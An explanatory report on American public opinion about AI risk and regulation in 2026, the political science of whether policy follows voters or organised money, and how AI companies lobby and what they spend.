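On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Other researchers backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but called the risk from present models low. Little of this was new, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but it reached a new audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

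After Coxon resigned, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But a poll taken only after the resignation can't measure its effect, and many people were already alarmed. The day after the resignation, Data for Progress released a poll in which 68% favoured a pause, and it must have done most or all of the interviews before the news spread.

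The best comparison comes from a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after three weeks of warnings about extinction. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, after the warnings, the figure was 53%, so people's overall view of AI in their own lives had not worsened.

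The figures on pace are much less useful because they come from different pollsters. In a Fox News poll in January, 59% said AI was moving too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 71% before the warnings, Dataconomy reported. AP-NORC's 64% in September looks like a rise of 5 points from the Fox News poll but a fall of 7 points from the Economist/YouGov poll.

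More people did come to see AI as a priority. The share choosing it in Navigator's polls rose by 4 points in the eight months to August, then by 10 points in the next two months. Even with only 1,000 interviews per poll, the later rise would be about three times the margin of error. The timing fits the warnings, but an election campaign with many fights over data centres was also under way. The warnings most likely made people who already disliked AI's direction think about it more.

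### Using AI

Companies sometimes hope that people will worry less about AI once they have used it themselves, and frequent users do worry less. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Anthropic, which sells AI, similarly found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who don't use it at all.

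These comparisons don't show whether using AI makes people like it or whether people who already like AI use it more. If use were the main cause, worry should have fallen as use spread, but it rose. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Over the same period, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. Gallup also found that both familiarity with AI and negative views of it had grown in every age group.

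Age groups don't fit the theory either. In Annenberg's summer survey, 37% of under-30s used AI many times a month or more, compared with 21% of people aged 65 and over. Yet the younger group was more likely to expect a negative impact (47% against 30%). Use may still soften some people's views, but other influences have been stronger. Using AI also does little to reduce support for regulation, since 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, 8 points fewer than non-users.

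### Fear for jobs

The share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. That is one of the largest recent shifts on any AI question that a pollster has repeated word for word. The share who answered "more harm than good" when asked about AI also rose over those eleven months.

If people wanted regulation mainly to protect their own jobs, the groups most afraid of losing work should want it most. Annenberg's survey of February and March allows a rough check:

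| Age | Worried about losing own job or hours to AI | Say government has done too little to regulate AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65+ | 8% | 73% |

Personal worry about work is a poor explanation for the size of the majority that wants more from the government. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their own work but the least likely to want this. People over 65, most of whom had no job to lose, wanted it most. Age groups differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that personal worry has no effect.

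People may instead be thinking of their children or the country. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority in AI policy, far more than the share who fear for their own jobs. People also have economic worries besides jobs. RealClearPolling described a survey in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

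### Party leaders

Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. AI is a partial test of this, because President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, while some AI company leaders have called for one so that regulation can catch up.

Party differences after the warnings were large. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. But when Annenberg had asked earlier whether the government had done too little, the party gap was 24 points in the winter and 22 in the summer. The questions differ, but the similar gaps suggest that much of the divide predates September.

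Many Republicans have also resisted the president's view. More than half said AI was moving too fast. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% backed a pause proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and support among Democrats was only 9 points higher. Among all adults, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. His opposition may have kept worry from growing among Republicans as it did among liberals, but Republicans may also have worried less because they trust a government run by their own party. A poll can't separate the two effects. To do that, a researcher would need to tell a random half of respondents where Trump stands and compare their answers with the other half's.

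### Persuasive messages

Random assignment makes an experiment better than a before-and-after comparison. If chance alone decides who reads which message, the groups should be alike in every other way, so a difference in their answers can be put down to the message.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) used this method to test the common complaint that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then rated their concern about different dangers.

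The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. A few thousand people read each kind of headline, so the experiment would probably have detected a fall of more than about 3 percentage points in the share worried about immediate harms.

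The experiment is a limited guide to politics. Participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, so the results can't show whether the added worry lasts a week or how an opposing campaign would affect it. Participants also didn't choose what to read, as people do in ordinary life.

Still, the polls of September 2026 fit its main result. After weeks of news about rogue AI, 52% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing it. The public seems able to fear both at once, so campaigners against extinction and those against discrimination have less reason to see each other as rivals for attention.

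Change Research's question about China is a little like a counter-message because it presents voters with the main argument against strict rules. Most voters still chose the rules, which suggests that this argument alone would not reverse the majority. But no randomly assigned group answered the same question without the mention of China, so the results don't show how many people the argument moved.

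### The public as a thermostat

Opinion on regulation can also move because regulation itself has changed. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out the idea in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), using American opinion on government spending. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is warm enough. In the same way, he found that when the government spent more on defence, fewer people wanted a further increase. His model is

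R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy a person prefers, P is the amount they think exists, and R is how much more they want. Suppose 0 means no AI regulation and 100 means a total ban. If Ruth prefers 80 and thinks the current level is 45, then R is 35. If a new law raises the level to 65, her R falls to 15, although her preference is still 80.

Most polls don't measure the size of R. They only record whether it is above zero, by asking if people want more regulation. Here is an invented country with five voters:

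| Situation | Perceived level (P) | Preferred levels (P*) | Want more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 45 | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 3 of 5 |
| Government repeals some rules | 35 | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 4 of 5 |
| Voters grow more afraid of AI | 45 | 30, 50, 60, 70, 90 | 4 of 5 |
| Government passes a strict law | 65 | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 1 of 5 |

Demand for regulation can rise in polls because people have become more worried or because they have noticed that rules were repealed, and the rise alone does not show which of these happened.

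Federal policy on AI has loosened since January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and the December 2025 order against state laws loosened it further. If people noticed, the thermostatic model predicts that more of them should want regulation. The polls offer weak support for this. The 6-point rise in Navigator's polls fits the prediction. Annenberg's share saying "too little" rose from 65% to 68% between its two surveys, but the plausible range runs from a 2-point fall to a 7-point rise. Both series also began after the revocation, so they miss the period when opinion should have shifted most.

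It isn't even clear that people thought regulation had decreased. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, and six companies signed a safety accord with the president in September. People can react only to rules they know about, and the White House has kept its testing framework for frontier models secret. AI systems have also become far more capable, which could make people want more regulation even if no rule changed. The evidence therefore fits growing fear of the technology just as well as it fits the thermostat model.

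The model predicts that if the new Congress passes one of the bills now under discussion, the share of Americans who want more regulation will fall. Passing a bill would therefore test the model. Opponents of the law may then wrongly see a drop as proof that the public has lost interest.

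## Does policy in general follow the public or organised money?

Governments may not adopt a rule even when two-thirds of voters want it. Political scientists have argued for decades over whether American policy follows ordinary people, the affluent or organised groups, mostly by studying older issues such as taxes, trade and health care. Much of the argument is about responsiveness, which is how much policy changes when public opinion changes.

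### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect a few companies to beat millions of voters. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups usually don't band together to pursue a common interest, because each member benefits from the group's success whether or not they help, a problem economists call free-riding. Many political scientists had assumed that such groups would form naturally.

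Suppose a tariff on imported sugar would bring four refiners $50 million each and cost 130 million households $3 each. The households would lose $390 million in total, nearly twice what the refiners would gain. Suppose also that either side could shift the tariff's chance of passing by 20 percentage points by spending $5 million on lobbying.

- One refiner, paying for the whole campaign alone, would gain 0.20 × $50 million, or $10 million on average. That is twice the cost.
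- All the households together would save 0.20 × $390 million, or $78 million on average. That is more than 15 times the cost.
- One household that gave $1 would pay for a five-millionth of the campaign. Its own average saving would be 0.20 × $3 ÷ 5,000,000, or about a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

Four cents from every household would pay for the campaign, but no household has a selfish reason to send it. The refiners have a milder version of this problem. Each would like the others to pay, but four companies can easily talk to one another and see who hasn't contributed.

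Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson argued that the successful ones offer something only members can have, such as the discounts from AARP, a lobby for older Americans. His theory explains less well why people give money to causes they believe in. It also explains little about voting, which takes much less effort than running a campaign and lets a large group punish a politician without organising, provided its members care enough about the issue.

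### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business power depends on how much voters care. For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. The countries adopted different rules, but in each one the rules matched what organised managers wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters had any opinion on takeover law, so politicians had little to gain from mastering it. They deferred to the managers' expertise and often left the details to working groups that included managers.

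Executive pay is also a matter of company law, but voters understand a chief executive's bonus and can get angry about it. Once newspapers covered pay heavily, politicians had a reason to compete over it, and the managers' expertise gave them less influence. Culpepper concluded that business tends to win on technical issues that get little public attention, and loses much of that advantage when attention rises.

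The direction of cause and effect is hard to establish. Companies may try to keep an issue out of the news, but an issue may also get into the news because companies are already losing. The best test would follow a single issue before and after an outside event, such as an accident, suddenly drew attention to it.

### Gilens and Page

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure whose wishes policy follows across many issues. They did not use the word "oligarchy" for their finding, but the article became famous for supposedly proving that America is one.

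They used 1,779 questions from national polls between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in policy. For each question they recorded four things:

- whether the government made the change within four years
- the estimated share of people in the middle of the income distribution (the 50th percentile) who favoured it, to represent average citizens
- the estimated share at the 90th percentile who favoured it, to represent economic elites
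- the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, including business groups such as the Chamber of Commerce and membership groups such as AARP and the National Rifle Association.

Polls usually record income in broad brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve to each question's results and read off the support at each percentile. For interest groups, he and Page calculated

net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

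where F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same total for opponents. The logarithms make each extra group count for less than the one before. Five strong supporters and no opponents score 1.79, while ten score 2.40.

They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor goes with the outcome when the others stay the same. Bashir (2015) reprints the main coefficients in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. A larger coefficient means that a group's support went with a bigger rise in the chance of a policy change.

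| Whose preferences | Tested alone | Tested together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens seem influential when their preferences are tested alone, but their estimated influence almost disappears once the model includes affluent people and interest groups. They estimated that a proposal had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45% chance if four in five did. Support among average citizens made almost no difference. Gilens and Page concluded that elites and business groups have substantial independent influence, while average citizens have little or none.

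### What the regression cannot show

A regression can't prove that affluent people caused these outcomes, because something outside the model, such as the views of the governing party, may have affected both their preferences and the outcomes. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a policy passes.

The 90th percentile also doesn't represent the very rich. Peter Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, puts it at a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they had found really belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but they couldn't test this with their data.

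The study is also weaker evidence about lobbying than people often assume. Gilens and Page recorded which side each interest group took, but not how much it spent. Business groups had a larger combined effect than membership groups, but Bashir points out that the two had roughly equal influence once Gilens and Page adjusted for the number of each. The data end eight years before court rulings made super PACs possible, and they leave out any proposal so unwelcome to powerful people that no pollster asked about it.

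### The rich and the middle class usually agree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), re-examined the same 1,779 questions. Majorities at the 50th and 90th income percentiles were on the same side in 1,594 cases (89.6%) and disagreed in the other 185. Of those 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle class 87 times (47%), a gap small enough to be due to chance.

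The rich and the middle class can also share priorities when their majorities disagree. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns gave an example in which 72% of the middle class favour more school funding and 52% favour a higher minimum wage, compared with 60% and 40% of the rich. Both groups favour school funding more, so a politician who listened only to the rich would still be more likely to deliver what the middle class wanted most. Enns called this coincidental representation. In Gilens's data, the two groups' levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

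The near-tie over the 185 disagreements hides a real advantage for the rich, however. In 107 of them the middle class wanted to keep things as they were, and keeping things as they are is easier. Branham and colleagues' counts allow a fairer comparison, between proposals that the rich liked more than the middle class did and proposals that the middle class liked more:

| Majority opinion | Rich liked it more | Middle class liked it more |
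| --- | --- | --- |
| Both in favour | 44% passed (204 of 463) | 35% passed (181 of 515) |
| On opposite sides | 37% passed (40 of 107) | 26% passed (20 of 78) |
| Both against | 28% passed (97 of 344) | 17% passed (46 of 272) |

Whatever the majorities wanted, a proposal was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the rich liked it more. The result in the middle row is borderline on its own because the row contains few cases, but the other two rows have the same gap and many more cases. Some of those cases overlap, though. Bashir found at least nine questions about a single trade agreement, NAFTA.

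Public support mattered too. When both majorities were in favour, 39% of proposals passed, compared with 23% when both were against. This doesn't show which group officials were listening to, but a 10-point edge is hard to describe as total control.

### Gilens and Page's answer

In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens argued that people can get the policy they want without having influence over it. If the middle class gets its way only when richer people happen to agree, it will stop getting its way as soon as they change their minds. He also denied that the two groups agree often enough to keep middle-income Americans satisfied. In a joint reply to their critics in May 2016, listed by the political science site Good Authority, he and Page stood by their finding that less affluent Americans have essentially no influence.

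Gilens had a good answer to one of Bashir's criticisms. Bashir had simulated a world in which average citizens had substantial influence, and the regression wrongly put that influence near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only the 2,500 or so of his 50,000 simulated datasets that most resembled the real results. That made an estimate near zero much more likely. When Gilens reran the simulation without this filter, and without reducing the outcome to a yes or no, the error occurred in fewer than 1% of trials.

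His reply doesn't affect the counts of who won, which involve no simulation. Nor does it answer Enns's newer objection. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 points, so that he could tell the groups apart. Enns showed that this can hide real influence through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when a researcher combines them. These invented figures give the chance that a proposal passes:

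| Support among the poor | Proposals the rich like more | Proposals the poor like more | Both kinds combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 35% | none | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 20% | about 33% |
| 70% | none | 30% | 30% |

For either kind of proposal, 20 more points of support among the poor raise the chance of passing by 10 points. In the combined column, more support among the poor seems to lower the chance slightly, because the proposals the poor support least are also the ones the rich like more.

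When Enns allowed for this in Gilens's real data, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. But he warned against taking these results as proof that officials listen to both groups equally. In his simulations, the corrected method gave almost the same numbers even when policy followed only the affluent, because the two groups' preferences are so alike. He concluded that one can't tell from these data which income group officials listen to.

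Enns then compared the public as a whole with interest groups, whose positions differ enough from public opinion for a regression to separate the two. Both the public and business groups seem to influence policy. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

The statistician Andrew Gelman asked how much this changes the political conclusion, since proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do still pass more often. In Gelman's *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), Enns answered that this pattern may not be an advantage. His article gives the example of a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It had 17% support among the affluent and 6% among the poor, but most of the affluent still opposed it, so a higher chance of passing did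 not help them.

Enns is right that the data do not support the claim that ordinary people have no influence. Gelman is also right that the affluent still have some advantage, though it may come from business groups, the very rich or politicians' own beliefs. Party may also explain it. In *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), Lax, Phillips and Zelizer studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and found that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent. When senators had to choose, party usually mattered more than income.

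### What lobbying money buys

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied organised money more directly in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure records and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, many of them obscure, rather than only the famous fights that researchers usually study. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues between 1999 and 2002.

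About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, but when policy did change, it usually changed a lot. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, while the side with more allies among senior officials won 78% of the time.

Money predicted outcomes so poorly partly because lobbyists rarely work alone. A large company may side with a small charity against another large company, so the two sides often have similar resources. In the sugar tariff example, the households might gain a powerful ally if a soft-drink maker also wanted cheap sugar.

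Lobbying could still be effective despite this result. If two sides each spend $10 million and cancel each other out, spending will not predict the winner, but either side might lose if it stopped. The sample also includes only issues that someone was paying a lobbyist to work on. Baumgartner and colleagues found that these reflected the concerns of business and the well-off far more than those of the poor. Money may therefore influence which issues Congress considers more than it influences who wins.

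### Why blocking is easier than passing

A bill's supporters usually have to win a series of decisions, while its opponents need to win only one. In Congress, a bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each house and then gain the president's signature. If supporters have an 80% chance at each of those five steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of passing is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

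The opponents win two times out of three, even though they are weaker at every step. Most Senate bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block a bill that most senators support.

Limited time also helps opponents. Congress can deal with only a small fraction of the bills that members introduce, and a bill dies if nobody acts on it before the two-year session ends. Opponents can often win by raising enough doubt that leaders turn to something else.

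The income data show a clear advantage for the status quo. The side that wanted no change won 125 of the 185 cases (68%) in which the rich and the middle class disagreed. Which side wanted no change predicted the winner better than which side was richer. Branham and colleagues found that even changes backed by majorities of the poor, the middle class and the rich passed only 40% of the time.

When Congress does nothing, an industry with few rules to obey benefits, but once a rule exists, its defenders have the advantage. In 2017, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress and still failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Legislators can weaken this protection by giving a law an expiry date, which forces its supporters to win again to keep it.

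### Predictions for AI rules

If a popular AI bill dies in committee, that fits almost every theory here and so is weak evidence for any of them. More specific predictions can separate them:

| Theory | Prediction for AI rules | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olson | A few companies pay for most of the lobbying, and public campaigns rely on large donors | Many small donors match the companies' spending |
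| Quiet politics | Companies do best on technical details and worse once an issue is in the news | Companies win as often on well-known issues as on obscure ones |
| Gilens and Page | Business and affluent opinion predict results better than average opinion does | Popular rules regularly pass against business and affluent opposition |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | The side defending current law usually wins, even against richer opponents | The richer side usually wins even when it needs a new law |

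Cases in which companies want the law to change are the most useful. Congress can block a new safety rule by doing nothing, which makes it hard to tell the effect of lobbying from the ordinary difficulty of passing a bill. A federal moratorium on state AI laws is different because its supporters need Congress to act. Well-funded supporters should be able to get one through if money dominates, but should usually fail if the status quo matters more.

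Disagreements between companies make these tests harder. If one AI company pays to promote a bill and another pays to stop it, organised money is on the winning side whatever happens. A fair test therefore has to record what each company wanted before the vote and how much each side spent.

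## How do AI companies lobby, and what do they spend?

Federal lobbying reports show roughly how much a company spent on influencing the US government, but not what it asked for. Anyone testing whether lobbying money shapes AI rules needs to know both, and has to use interviews, news coverage and companies' public statements to find out what the companies wanted.

### What companies have to disclose

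The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their spending to Congress every quarter. Outside lobbying firms report what each client pays them. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) puts the current thresholds at $16,000 a quarter for a company's own lobbying and $3,500 for an outside firm. The reports also list the subjects lobbyists worked on and the parts of government they contacted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) says Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter of 2026 included export controls and AI safety standards. Such a list doesn't show whether a company wanted stricter or looser standards.

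A company reports one total for all its lobbying. If it spends $2 million on taxes, immigration and AI, outsiders can't tell how much went to AI. Trade associations, which lobby for many companies at once, don't divide their spending by topic either, so nobody can work out how much of a member's dues paid for AI lobbying.

Lobbying reports leave out some paid advice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, an AI defence company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private. The reports also leave out grants to think tanks and universities, and election spending comes under separate rules.

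### Totals that measure different things

Several organisations add up these reports, and their totals differ mainly because they count different things. Issue One, a political reform group, published *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* in April 2026, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, published *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* in October. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives the figure for Meta alone.

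| Total | Period | Whose spending | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost $130 million | All of 2025 | Any client of an outside lobbying firm | Filings that mention AI or related terms | Bloomberg Government |
| $20 million | January–March 2026 | 11 technology companies and their trade associations | Federal lobbying on all subjects | Issue One |
| About $7.5 million | July–September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Federal lobbying on all subjects | POGO |
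| $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | Meta | Federal lobbying on all subjects | Gold |

Bloomberg Government's $130 million figure leaves out what companies spent on their own lobbyists, so it misses part of the spending on AI. It also overstates what clients paid outside firms to lobby on AI, because it counts the whole fee even when the work covered other issues, such as taxes and trade. The search terms included "robotics" and "smart glasses" as well.

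The same method makes growth hard to interpret. Outside firms' AI-related income was 38% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but a client that only started listing AI alongside its usual subjects would have added its entire fee to the total. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that every client now has AI embedded in its business.

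POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million that quarter, which would leave $2.9 million for Nvidia. But it also reports that Anthropic alone, at just under $2 million, outspent Nvidia. Double counting is one possible explanation for the discrepancy, because a company's own report normally includes what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts that money twice.

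Company figures from a single source are safer to compare. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, used Issue One's analysis to give these first-quarter totals, with some of the 2025 figures worked out here from the changes she reported:

| Company | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | About $8.0 million | $7.1 million |
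| Alphabet (Google's parent) | About $3.7 million | $4.13 million |
| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.56 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1.02 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled and OpenAI's nearly doubled, but the four companies together spent only about 9% more because Meta cut back. Google and Microsoft kept their spending close to its usual level in the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The growth is mostly among young companies that used to lobby very little.

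### What the other side spends

Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for safety, consumer and labour groups. These groups file the same kind of report as AI companies, so a trade union's total, for example, covers wages, pensions and trade as well as AI. Many advocacy groups are also charities, which can lose their tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of their work.

The best available substitute is a count of lobbyists. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Cheng and Tanglis showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with the AI industry.

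In a count of lobbyists, someone who spent an afternoon on AI counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. "Industry" also includes businesses that are fighting AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI developers to respect its members' copyrights, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, close to what Nvidia paid. The songwriters' group ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic or Apple did. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, hospitals, universities and banks could also try to shape AI rules in their favor, since AI threatens their business.

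### The means of influence

Lobbying in the legal sense is only one way to influence policy. Wei and colleagues studied the wider range of methods AI companies use. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a list of possible methods and asked which were most relevant to AI policy.

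| Means of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Officials' deference to experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

These numbers reflect what experts noticed and don't measure whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and it left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

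If a senator takes up Ruth's proposal for independent testing of frontier models, companies can influence the bill before anyone writes it by changing which problem the senator wants to solve. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would let China win an AI race, or urging officials to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in hospitals, rather than the models themselves. Companies can also publish their own safety practices first, as Anthropic did in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. One think-tank executive worried that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. The practices may be good, but a senator who starts from them may never consider whether companies should do more.

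A newer paper, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), also found a great deal of agenda-setting. It searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and recorded 249 instances. Attempts to shape the debate were among the most common, and the argument that regulation stifles innovation came up most often. But the articles appeared around the final EU negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits (University of Edinburgh, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*), and reporters covering such events are bound to quote people arguing about regulation. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much capture occurred.

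Changing one definition in a draft bill can decide whom the law covers. Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If a company persuades the drafters to make that threshold ten times higher, the law no longer covers a model trained with five times the original amount, even though every safety requirement remains. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies had tried this with the EU's AI Act, and had also sought a wide exemption for open-source models.

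The staff will also need expert advice, because few know how to test a frontier model. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, which can choose what to share. Interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Technology companies have also helped pay for technical advisers in congressional offices. A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical expertise made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could reflect industry influence, or the advisers may have spotted rules that wouldn't work.

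Outside experts may depend on the companies too, since academics often need a company's money, data or computing power to study large models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that weak disclosure norms give companies considerable power over the direction of academic work. A company can fund researchers who already agree with it and leave the rest short of money, without paying anyone to change their mind. This influence has limits, however. Birhane and colleagues list big technology companies as major sponsors of two AI ethics conferences, yet those conferences published both their study and the one by Wei and colleagues.

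Hiring former officials gives a company people who know how Congress works and whom to call. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. In Washington, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The experts disagreed about how much such connections matter, and some expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret. Firms with these connections have gained business. BGR Group, where a former aide from Trump's first White House leads the defence practice, more than doubled its AI-related income in 2025.

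Companies also try to influence officials by persuading the public. One trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about good uses of AI, and Meta ran a campaign presenting data centres as good for farming towns. Companies can also benefit from news coverage they don't pay for. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the New York Times in which 67% of quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. But an article can quote a company without agreeing with it, and two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some news outlets strongly oppose the technology industry.

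### Companies want different things

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though the same article notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois, Munis reported. OpenAI supported one that would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported one that would make developers publish safety and child-protection plans and report dangerous incidents. Publishing a plan is a much weaker requirement than passing an independent test.

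The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised in 2023 to fund candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI. The firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than triple what it paid in 2024.

Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against AI regulation. A company might therefore endorse a rule while its membership dues help fund lobbying against it.

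### Do companies ask for rules to hurt their rivals?

When an AI company asks for regulation, critics often suspect that it wants to burden its competitors. The economist George Stigler made the general argument in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. If a testing law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would lose 25%.

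Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this argument to AI. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape any technology-specific rules to protect their position, and would rather rely on general laws against fraud and negligence. One precedent is the tobacco company Philip Morris, which lobbied for federal tobacco regulation in the 2000s. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, thinks it is easy to see this as an attempt to keep out new competitors.

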